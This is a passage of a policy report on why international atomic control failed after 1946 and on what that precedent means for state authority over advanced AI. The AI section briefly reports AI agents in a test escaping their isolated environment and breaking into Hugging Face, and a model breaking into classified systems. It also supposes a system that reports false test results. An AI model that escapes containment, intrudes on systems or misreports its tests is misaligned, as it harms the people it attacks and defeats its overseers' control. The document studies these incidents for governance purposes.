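On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb above a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another there under water. Between the tests, Baruch's staff were explaining to the other delegations how the United States would eventually give up the bomb. The armed forces had been planning the tests since the winter, to learn how ships would stand up to the bomb, and had not timed them to affect the talks. But *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, said they showed that the Americans wanted to perfect the weapon rather than restrict it.

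In the same month, Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Alexandre Parodi of France complained that the UNAEC had worked fast and found only obstacles. He persuaded the commission to ask its scientific committee whether effective control was possible. In the autumn the scientists, including the Soviet member, reported that they had found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. They were careful not to say whether governments would accept it.

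In October a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, spoke privately to Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev said his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet government to accept inspection.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, took the dispute to the General Assembly on 29 October. He attacked the Baruch Plan as an attempt to keep an American monopoly and called for a general reduction of armaments that would include a ban on the bomb. He also warned that other countries might one day answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs and something more. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb almost three years later.

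Later in the session, Molotov conceded that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. The Soviet Union would then be unable to veto individual factory visits, but it would keep its veto over punishment. On 14 December the Assembly passed a resolution calling for an early ban on atomic weapons and for control within the framework of the Security Council, which gave Gromyko new wording to cite against Baruch.

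By then Baruch was pressing for a vote. Gromyko told Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) that the UNAEC had resolved on 13 November to report to the Council by the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch put forward the recommendations he wanted in the report. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would leave the UNAEC on 31 December, when their terms on the Council ended, so a delay would have meant persuading three new members.

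Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. He returned on 30 December and asked the delegates to go through them item by item, but did not ask for a vote on his own statement. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune, describes a last Dutch attempt to narrow the disagreement by voting on the veto clauses separately, an idea the Dutch delegate then dropped. The Commission's report passed that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

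Kihss thought the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. This proved far too hopeful in March, when Gromyko attacked international ownership and unlimited inspection. In December he had spoken mostly about the veto, and the American insistence on removing it had let him postpone the harder argument about who could enter Soviet factories.

### Where the vote took place

The final vote on the plan, in December 1946, took place in the UNAEC. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and some accounts say the Soviet Union defeated the plan there. Kihss reported the vote from the UNAEC meeting, and in January Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulated Baruch on the plan's acceptance "by the Commission". The Security Council received the UNAEC's report on 31 December, which some histories give as the date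 of the vote, and debated the report in the new year.

The abstentions did not stop the UNAEC from adopting the report by majority. The Soviet Union could use its veto only later, in the Security Council, and it could also refuse to sign a treaty. Baruch had won the vote and resigned on 4 January, considering his task complete, but he did not have the Soviet agreement he most needed.

### The end of the UNAEC

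In March 1947 the Security Council voted unanimously for the UNAEC to continue its work. That June the Soviet Union proposed an international body that would inspect atomic plants from time to time. The majority thought this much too weak, since countries would still own the plants. By May 1948 the UNAEC had concluded that it was making no progress and recommended suspending its work.

The Council took this up in June. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, said the American proposal to suspend the talks was designed to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on banning the bomb (UN Security Council, 1948). The Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution approving the majority's reports, and the Council sent them to the General Assembly without endorsing them.

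That November, the Assembly asked the UNAEC to try again. The UNAEC stopped work again in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test. In January 1952 the Assembly dissolved it and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which also had to deal with armies and conventional weapons.

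## Why international control failed

By the time the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC, the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Some historians blame Stalin, who wanted a bomb, and others blame an American government that did not want to give up its own. The American plan also had problems that would have troubled friendlier governments. One side would have had to reveal its secrets first, and inspectors who could find hidden plants could also have helped an enemy target them.

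Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that if any one cause had been removed, the others would still have prevented an agreement.

### Stalin's commitment to a bomb

Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom. He was fully committed to building a bomb from August 1945, according to the historians David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, as reported by Zaidi and Dafoe. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, because he thought he could catch up with the Americans or offset their bombs with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign missions inspect the country.

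Forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman meant to keep the American bombs. Gromyko's account doesn't settle whether Stalin would have built a bomb anyway or built one because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. If the second is true, American policy was part of the reason international control failed.

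Gromyko was speaking long after the events, and he had carried out Stalin's policy rather than made it. The Soviet government's actions at the time are better evidence. After a year of talks, it would still accept only occasional inspection of nationally owned plants. But the Americans never offered to stop making bombs first, which would have tested how firm Stalin was. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Stalin would almost certainly have refused the Baruch Plan, but the claim that he would have refused every possible offer is partly a guess.

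### What the Americans would give up

International control had sincere supporters in Washington, including the consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but many of the most powerful officials supported it only weakly. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the alternative to an enforceable ban was exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies.

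Officials also thought the bomb gave them leverage over other governments. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, point out that even discussing international control risked weakening that leverage.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers believed their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, presenting the plan as a propaganda ploy by Baruch. When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation in January 1947, he called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal," although the Soviet Union, whose agreement he needed, had abstained. The remark made sense if the aim was to win over public opinion.

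It is harder to show that the Americans were insincere from the beginning. Even Byrnes, who had hoped to use the monopoly as leverage, accepted a plan for international control in December 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to have a proposal drawn up, but he lost interest by mid-1946, when he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. American bad faith therefore explains Baruch's rigidity in the summer and autumn of 1946 better than it explains the failure as a whole.

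Even a President who sincerely wanted international control would have faced public opposition at home. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

### Who had to disclose first

Henry Wallace's July letter to Truman, which dismissed the dispute over the veto, also contained the best-known American criticism of the plan's timetable. Wallace (1946) called for "mutual trust and confidence" and argued that the Baruch Plan would not produce it. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Baruch was asking the Soviet government to show both its cards at once, after which the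 Americans would decide whether to continue the game.

Truman had asked Wallace for the letter, but he does not seem to have treated it as serious analysis. In a diary entry at the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his staff that he had received "a great political document" and giving it to Byrnes. Wallace's department published the letter in September, when it seemed likely to leak, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion" in October, and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had "created the impasse".

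Baruch had a partial defence, because the United States would also have disclosed something early. The covering letter to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in the text at the Nuclear Museum, describes at least four points at which the United States would disclose information, beginning while the UN and national legislatures were still discussing the plan. But the Americans would begin with theory, much of which foreign physicists already knew, while the Soviet Union would first have to reveal where its uranium was, which it could not make secret again if the Americans withdrew.

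A small example with invented numbers shows when a country in this position should refuse an agreement. Each number is how much better or worse off a government would be than with no agreement.

| Outcome | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Both complete the agreement | 10 | 10 |
| The Soviet Union discloses, then the United States stops | −30 | 15 |
| The United States disarms, then the Soviet Union stops | 15 | −30 |

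If the Soviet Union has to go first and believes that the Americans will complete the agreement with probability p, its expected result is 10p − 30(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75, so the Soviet Union should refuse if it thinks the chance is lower. In general, a country that would gain G from a completed agreement and lose L if the other side stopped halfway should refuse to go first whenever p is below L/(G + L).

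In this example the Americans also do better by stopping (15) than by finishing (10). The Soviet government would therefore need some other reason to expect them to finish, such as the damage to America's reputation if they didn't. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would instead have destroyed its bombs first and then had to hope that the Soviet Union would accept inspection. With these numbers, the United States should also have refused unless it was at least 75 per cent confident that the Soviet Union would do so.

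Smaller steps would have helped. If each government had given up a third of what it had promised and then waited for the other to do the same, the Soviet Union would never have risked more than a third of its concessions without a matching American one. If losing that third meant a loss of 10, it could have accepted while only 50 per cent confident that the United States would reciprocate. Such steps were possible for American bombs, which could be handed over in batches, but not for the location of a Soviet plant, which could only be disclosed all at once.

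American domestic politics made a flexible timetable harder to achieve. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes left important passages about proceeding in stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow in December 1945, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

A fairer order of steps would have removed a good reason for the Soviet government to refuse, but the government probably had others. According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, even Wallace conceded that it might prefer to stall until it had equal atomic strength. Lindsay's talk with Sobolev in October had also suggested other reasons for refusal.

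### Inspection as a threat

Inspections can endanger a country even when it has nothing to hide about its bombs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off and models it mathematically.

In the model, an inspecting state wants to prevent an inspected state from arming in secret. It offers the inspected state a better settlement of their disputes in return for compliance. If it catches the inspected state cheating, it withdraws the offer and may go to war or build up its own weapons.

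For an agreement to work, inspection has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. In slightly simplified notation, this requires

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

k is the cost of one secret attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and t is the chance that the inspecting state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught. S is what the two states together gain from having an agreement, and δ, which is less than one, is the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most that the cheat can expect to lose, since the other state will find out by the time the new weapons appear. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The minimum level of inspection is the lowest t that satisfies this condition.

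Inspection must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. This requires

1 + δA(t) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(t) is what the inspecting state could expect from a war or an arms race, and it rises with t because better inspection reveals more of the other state's weaknesses. N is what the inspected state could expect if it expels the inspectors and succeeds in arming, and V is what it could expect if it tries and fails. The disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, so the right side is the total value the two states can divide over time. The left side adds the value of the current period, which they have already divided, to what each could get by openly breaking the agreement. The highest value of t that satisfies this condition is the maximum safe level of inspection.

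An agreement needs inspectors if the inspecting state's own spies cannot detect enough to deter cheating. No agreement is possible when any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also be too dangerous to accept. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating.

Zaidi and Dafoe apply this argument to 1946, and the evidence fits it well. American military planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about the country. A survey of Soviet uranium and atomic plants would have given them much of the information they lacked. Some prominent Americans, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military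 analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed telling the Soviet government to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic plants.

The United States had weaknesses to hide as well. In January 1946 its planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the country had about seven. A Soviet inspector who saw the stockpile would have learned that the Americans could not carry out such an attack. The British Admiralty had opposed inspection in the 1930s for a similar reason, because its stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low and other countries did not know it.

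The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants found a way to reduce the minimum level of inspection. Their plan made any national uranium mine a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what the ore was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to make military ones easier to detect, but say their model does not cover such bans. Even under the consultants' plan, someone would have had to search the Soviet Union for uranium, and that search would have been the dangerous part of inspection.

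Another assumption of the model is that states want weapons for what they can win with them, in war or in negotiations. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly for prestige, even completely safe inspection might not have been enough.

Later negotiations suggest that governments can sometimes ease the problem. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which let each superpower count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. Mobile missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty that followed limited inspectors' access, and a sensor at a missile factory could identify a banned missile without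 revealing the design of permitted ones.

The second example is less conclusive than the first because Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader by the time the Soviet position changed. Coe and Vaynman recount that Soviet political leaders came to see their generals' objections to inspection as a way to hide waste and incompetence. Better inspection methods and a different government both made the treaty easier to reach, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

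### The misjudged Soviet programme

Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it had only poor uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use it quickly. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up to buy ore for the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium supply. The buying programme was secret, so most people who heard his forecast could not check his assumption about Soviet ore.

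Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could get good ore and build a bomb much sooner than Groves predicted. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules prevented them from arguing the point properly. The public gave Groves's predictions special weight because he presumably knew the most secrets.

Many officials also looked down on Soviet industry. In 1948 Groves described the contest with the Soviet Union in the *Saturday Evening Post* as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". In 1946 the Air Force dismissed German newspaper reports that Soviet engineers were copying the B-29, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima. It became concerned only when three copies appeared at an air show the next year. One American war plan assumed that the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956.

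The Soviet economy was poor and badly damaged, as the officials believed, but it was still very large. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Carl Shulman's calculation that Soviet national output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, so a dictator who wanted a bomb badly enough could pay for one. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme eventually cost more than the American one.

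Groves approved the August 1945 publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Americans had made the bomb, partly to show the public where the money had gone. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped Soviet scientists working on a bomb in early 1946.

The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. In October 1947, by contrast, about 60 per cent of Americans in one survey wrongly thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

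Better forecasts of Soviet progress would have given American leaders a reason to bargain while they still had an atomic monopoly to give up. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of this progress could also have prompted a preventive war, so it is unclear whether the misjudgement made the outcome worse.

### Muddle and the domestic bill

American policy also suffered from poor organisation. Bush wrote to Stimson in November 1945 that he had "never participated in anything that was so completely unorganized or so irregular". When Stimson presented his ideas to the Cabinet that September, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. Byrnes tried to keep atomic diplomacy to himself and shut out influential members of Congress, who then undermined him.

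The fight over the domestic bill made this worse. In February 1946 Truman (1946) told McMahon that the new American commission should be ready to carry out any international agreement at once, so he had good reason to want the law soon. But Congress was debating military control at home while the State Department was planning international control, and people tended to take the same side on both. Conservatives who supported the Army on the domestic bill also adopted its doubts about an international authority. Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on the domestic bill than on analysing the international plans. They might otherwise have noticed earlier how much the plan relied on denaturing, or how its timetable would look to the Soviet government.

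Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a clearer and better-informed process would have led to an agreement, and they are probably right. A well-organised American government could have offered a fairer timetable and avoided the dispute over the veto, but it could not have made Stalin welcome inspectors.

### Whether an earlier approach could have worked

The argument that an opportunity was missed depends on what might have happened before the plans of 1946. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach the Soviet government in 1944, while the two countries were still allies and nobody had a bomb. In September 1945, Stimson proposed a direct agreement between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, and the other two would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

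An approach to Stalin in 1944 would have come before his full commitment to building a bomb, which historians date to August 1945. It would also have avoided a public contest at the UN in which most countries voted with the Americans. Stalin knew from his spies that his allies were hiding the project from him, so they would have lost little by telling him and might have made him less suspicious.

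Neither proposal explained how to verify an agreement, and Zaidi and Dafoe call Stimson's covenant poorly thought out because it had no safeguards or punishments. Sooner or later the Americans would have asked to inspect Soviet territory, and Stalin would have had the same reasons to refuse. It is also unclear whether Roosevelt would have done better than Truman if he had lived. Craig and Radchenko think Truman was at first more inclined to co-operate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end. An earlier approach might have improved relations, and it was worth trying because it would have required little, but it probably would not have led to international control.

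Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced international control. It might have happened if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position in the world, or if the United States had stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats. It might also have happened if the two countries had had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or if their leaders had cared far more about the long-term danger of an arms race. Rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces could also have helped, by making an even bargain easier to find.

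Using force would have put one country in control instead of an international authority, and it was less practical than its supporters thought. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of Europe in a war.

The Soviet Union's acceptance of a junior position is the easiest of these to imagine, because Stalin's death alone might have brought it about. Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Research on later cases gives this some support. In a book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. But a new Soviet leader would still have faced an American monopoly and a timetable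 that favoured the Americans.

Stalin's death is also the kind of shock Zaidi and Dafoe mean when they caution that the period is a single case. Their claim that the failure had many causes is consistent with their claim that one large accident might have changed the result, because several of those causes stemmed from Stalin's character. Nobody can rerun 1946 without him, so this one failure can't establish how often such negotiations fail.

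### Which causes would recur

Several causes were specific to 1946. Stalin controlled Soviet policy and distrusted nearly all foreigners. The Soviet Union was so closed that outsiders knew little about its industry, and no satellite could yet photograph it. The Americans had built their weapon in secret and revealed it by destroying two cities, so governments had only months to think about control. Congress was writing the domestic law at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union were also falling out over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe, though an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that countries have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

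Other causes would affect almost any country with a lead and the rival trying to catch up. The leader will want to see what the rival has before giving anything up, and the rival will fear that the leader will then give up nothing. Each will worry about what inspectors might learn. The leader is also likely to overestimate its lead, because it knows how hard its own work was and sees little of the rival's. Its officials value the lead, so they will easily believe that the terms they prefer are the most they can safely offer.

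How serious these problems are depends on the technology and the countries. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier between open societies, and where a country can monitor its rival from a distance. They also suggest an outside body that would see everything and report only whether a country was complying. This could remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the body to keep their secrets. Iraq had reason to distrust the UN teams searching for its banned weapons in the 1990s, because American intelligence officers reportedly joined them and used the visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq obstructed inspections of his palaces and security offices even after it had given up the weapons, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had them.

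## The case for placing transformative AI under a state authority

A national government could take charge of the AI systems on its own territory without foreign inspectors or the consent of its rivals. Supporters of state authority therefore look mainly to the domestic side of the atomic precedent, where Congress settled on a civilian commission about ten months after the first bill was introduced.

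Advocates of state authority over AI disagree about how much the government should take over. Some want the government to own the most capable systems. It could also leave those systems with the companies and keep only a veto over what they train and release, which would still give it the final decision.

### What supporters take from the atomic programme

In late 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark responded that "an AGI race is a suicide race". The article also reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warned in March 2025 that a country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence,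 meaning AI far more capable than people, would provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Some American generals had similar ideas about Soviet atomic plants in the 1940s.

The wartime project is an odd model for public control, since the Army ran it in secret and most of Congress knew nothing about it. The institutions that followed it are more useful models, and Daniel Poneman, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014, based his proposal on them. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, written before Trump's second term, he suggested giving the Department of Energy a central role in developing AI and making it safe.

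The department pays companies and universities to run its 17 national laboratories, an arrangement that goes back to the Manhattan Project's contracts with firms such as DuPont. Some 14,000 federal officials supervise about 95,000 contractor staff, "at least theoretically", as Poneman puts it. He thinks the laboratories could help several AI companies at once without leaking one company's secrets to another. The Idaho National Laboratory already does this for competing nuclear reactor designers by keeping its teams of scientists apart.

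On security, Poneman argues that the department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets since 1946 and that its contractors are used to the rules. Companies also have an economic incentive to spend less on security than the country would want. If a foreign government steals a company's model weights, the company loses some business, but the whole country bears the military risk.

Events in July 2026 gave this argument some support. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that use software tools and work for hours without a person's approval) began exchanging techniques on an improvised message board. Without being told to, some escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But government networks may be no safer. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of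 the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, governments' decades of experience keeping secrets from human spies may not have prepared them to keep secrets from AI.

Other supporters care most about accountability. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that rich owners should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Voters can't remove a company's board as they can a government. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists raised a similar objection in 1945 to a commission that answered to nobody.

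People who want a regulator tend to cite the later Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors under federal licence. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, credit the Act with letting private industry develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and want similarly clear and centralised rules for AI. Poneman also takes the 1954 Act as his model for legislation. He argues that Congress should write the rules for AI early, because engineers built the internet without much security and adding it later has been difficult and expensive.

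The 1954 Act is a better fit for an industry that already belongs to private firms, but its history makes it less reassuring as a precedent. Congress allowed private reactors to be licensed after the government had owned the whole field for eight years, and the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten. An AI regulator would start without any such ownership and would have to learn about the technology from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

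### What Washington has done since 2025

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compared the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and resources from private partners in one secure platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and have AI agents test hypotheses. The Secretary had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one national problem.

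This is close to the partnership Poneman wanted. According to Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of compute to it. But the order gives the government authority only over its own platform and the partners who choose to use it, so a company can join the Genesis Mission and still decide for itself what to train and release elsewhere.

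The government came much closer to exercising final authority in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and security that, according to Miotti, set up voluntary government reviews of models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees, and that it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed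 the Commerce Department had sent it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model.

For 18 days the government had kept two of the world's most capable AI systems from the public without owning them or having a law written for the purpose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive's formal reach was limited, since the government did not order Anthropic to retrain the models or give up the weights, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell them apart from foreigners quickly enough.

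In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". Anthropic had just received an unexplained order, so it had an obvious interest in a process with rules. Even so, a leading developer was accepting a legal veto over its own products, a kind of control that American industry fought hard to avoid in many other fields.

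After the Hugging Face break-in, the White House relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor would check it again, and a committee of independent directors would receive the results.

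The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. For now the accord creates no legal duties, no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a definition of the new term within 60 days. The definition could matter more than the name, because any law that gives the government authority over AI has to specify which systems it covers. The 1946 Act could do this easily because fissionable material is a physical substance.

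On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and on what the government's role should be. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it is also chartered to find ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, so it was not set up to seek new ones. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to target foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who might misuse or compromise American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

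None of these measures gave a federal body general power to license, own or shut down a company's AI system. The June directive suggests that a president can sometimes get the same result without that power and need not give reasons.

### The roles of the 1946 Act applied to AI

A law modelled on the 1946 Act would have to assign the same roles for AI that Congress assigned for atomic energy. The comparison in the table is original to this report, and the third column describes a hypothetical law that neither Poneman nor the other supporters have proposed.

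| Role | The 1946 Act | A similar law for AI | United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the essential material | The commission owned all fissionable material. | A commission would own the weights of the most capable systems. | Developers own their weights. |
| Run the plants | Companies ran them under contract. | Developers would train and run systems under contract. | Developers run systems for their own customers. |
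| Order retraining or shutdown | The commission could close a plant or recall a bomb for changes. | The commission would be each system's principal. | The developer decides, although the government can restrict foreign access. |
| Hand a system to the military | The President could order the commission to deliver bombs. | The President could order the commission to provide a system. | The developer agrees to a contract. |
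| Settle disputes with the military | The President had the final decision. | The President would have the final decision. | Companies and the armed forces negotiate, or go to court. |
| Oversee | A joint committee of Congress had a right to full information. | A joint committee would see test results and reports of incidents. | Company directors and auditors check under the accord, and Congress can investigate. |

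Suppose a contractor trains a system for the commission, and the armed forces use it to plan their supplies. Engineers discover that the system has been reporting false test results, and the commission orders it to stop until the engineers can retrain it. The generals object because they are in the middle of a crisis. Under a law like the 1946 Act, the Secretary of Defense could take the dispute to the President, and the commission's order would stand unless the President overruled it. The engineers could build the system to follow this order of authority. This would settle the problem in the earlier example of the chip company and the defence ministry, where nobody had decided in advance whose orders counted.

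The comparison is weaker when the commission hands a system over. When the commission delivered a bomb, it had one bomb fewer and could ask for it back. If it delivered model weights, it would still have its own copy, and the armed forces could make as many more as they liked. With enough compute, they could also retrain a copy to accept a general as its principal. The commission could prevent this by keeping the weights in its own data centres and letting the armed forces use the system remotely, but officers would object that the connection might fail in a war. Forrestal made much the same complaint about custody of the bomb in 1948, and within about a decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The government could fit coded locks to bombs it had handed over, but a lock that consists of training is much less secure if the people holding the weights can retrain the system.

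### Taking AI from private owners

The most common objection to copying the 1946 Act is that the American government already owned its atomic plants, whereas AI belongs to private companies. The transfer of January 1947 moved property from one part of the government to another. Poneman concedes that the comparison with the Manhattan Project "breaks down rather quickly" because private firms have most of the researchers, the intellectual property and the money.

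A government that wanted to own AI would have to take it from private companies. The American constitution requires just compensation for private property taken for public use, and the largest AI companies are extremely valuable. Ackerman wants the government to take the companies without rescuing their owners, and in a second column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he jokingly suggests giving them "$20 and bus fare". A court would probably award them far more. Presidents also can't count on being able to act alone. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

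The government might also lose the researchers. Most of the famous scientists had left Los Alamos by the time the AEC took over, even though they had already been working on a government project. AI researchers who joined a private company for the pay or the freedom could leave for another country. Poneman points out that the national laboratories have traditionally built new supercomputers every six years, while Nvidia and AMD planned to release new AI chips every year. A commission that worked at the laboratories' pace would soon own an outdated system.

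Some critics think the AEC's record is a reason to reject state ownership. An opinion article summarised by OODA Loop argues that the commission put bombs ahead of electricity, and that private competition might have cut the cost of power to almost nothing. The first claim is right, since the commission's advisers chose that priority within five weeks of the handover. The second is very hard to believe, because companies have been able to own reactors since 1954 and their electricity has never been close to free.

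In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes the broader argument that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or government ownership, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. Congress accepted one in 1946, and few people now think it should have left the production of atomic bombs to the market.

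Supporters can also answer that the state can have the final say without ownership. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim, a business professor, describes proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. His main precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Lilienthal ran before he joined the AEC. In the 1920s Congress refused Henry Ford's bid for the government's factories and dam on the Tennessee River, and it later expanded public control of the region's electric power. This precedent has the same weakness as the AEC, because the government had built the dam and only had to decline to sell it.

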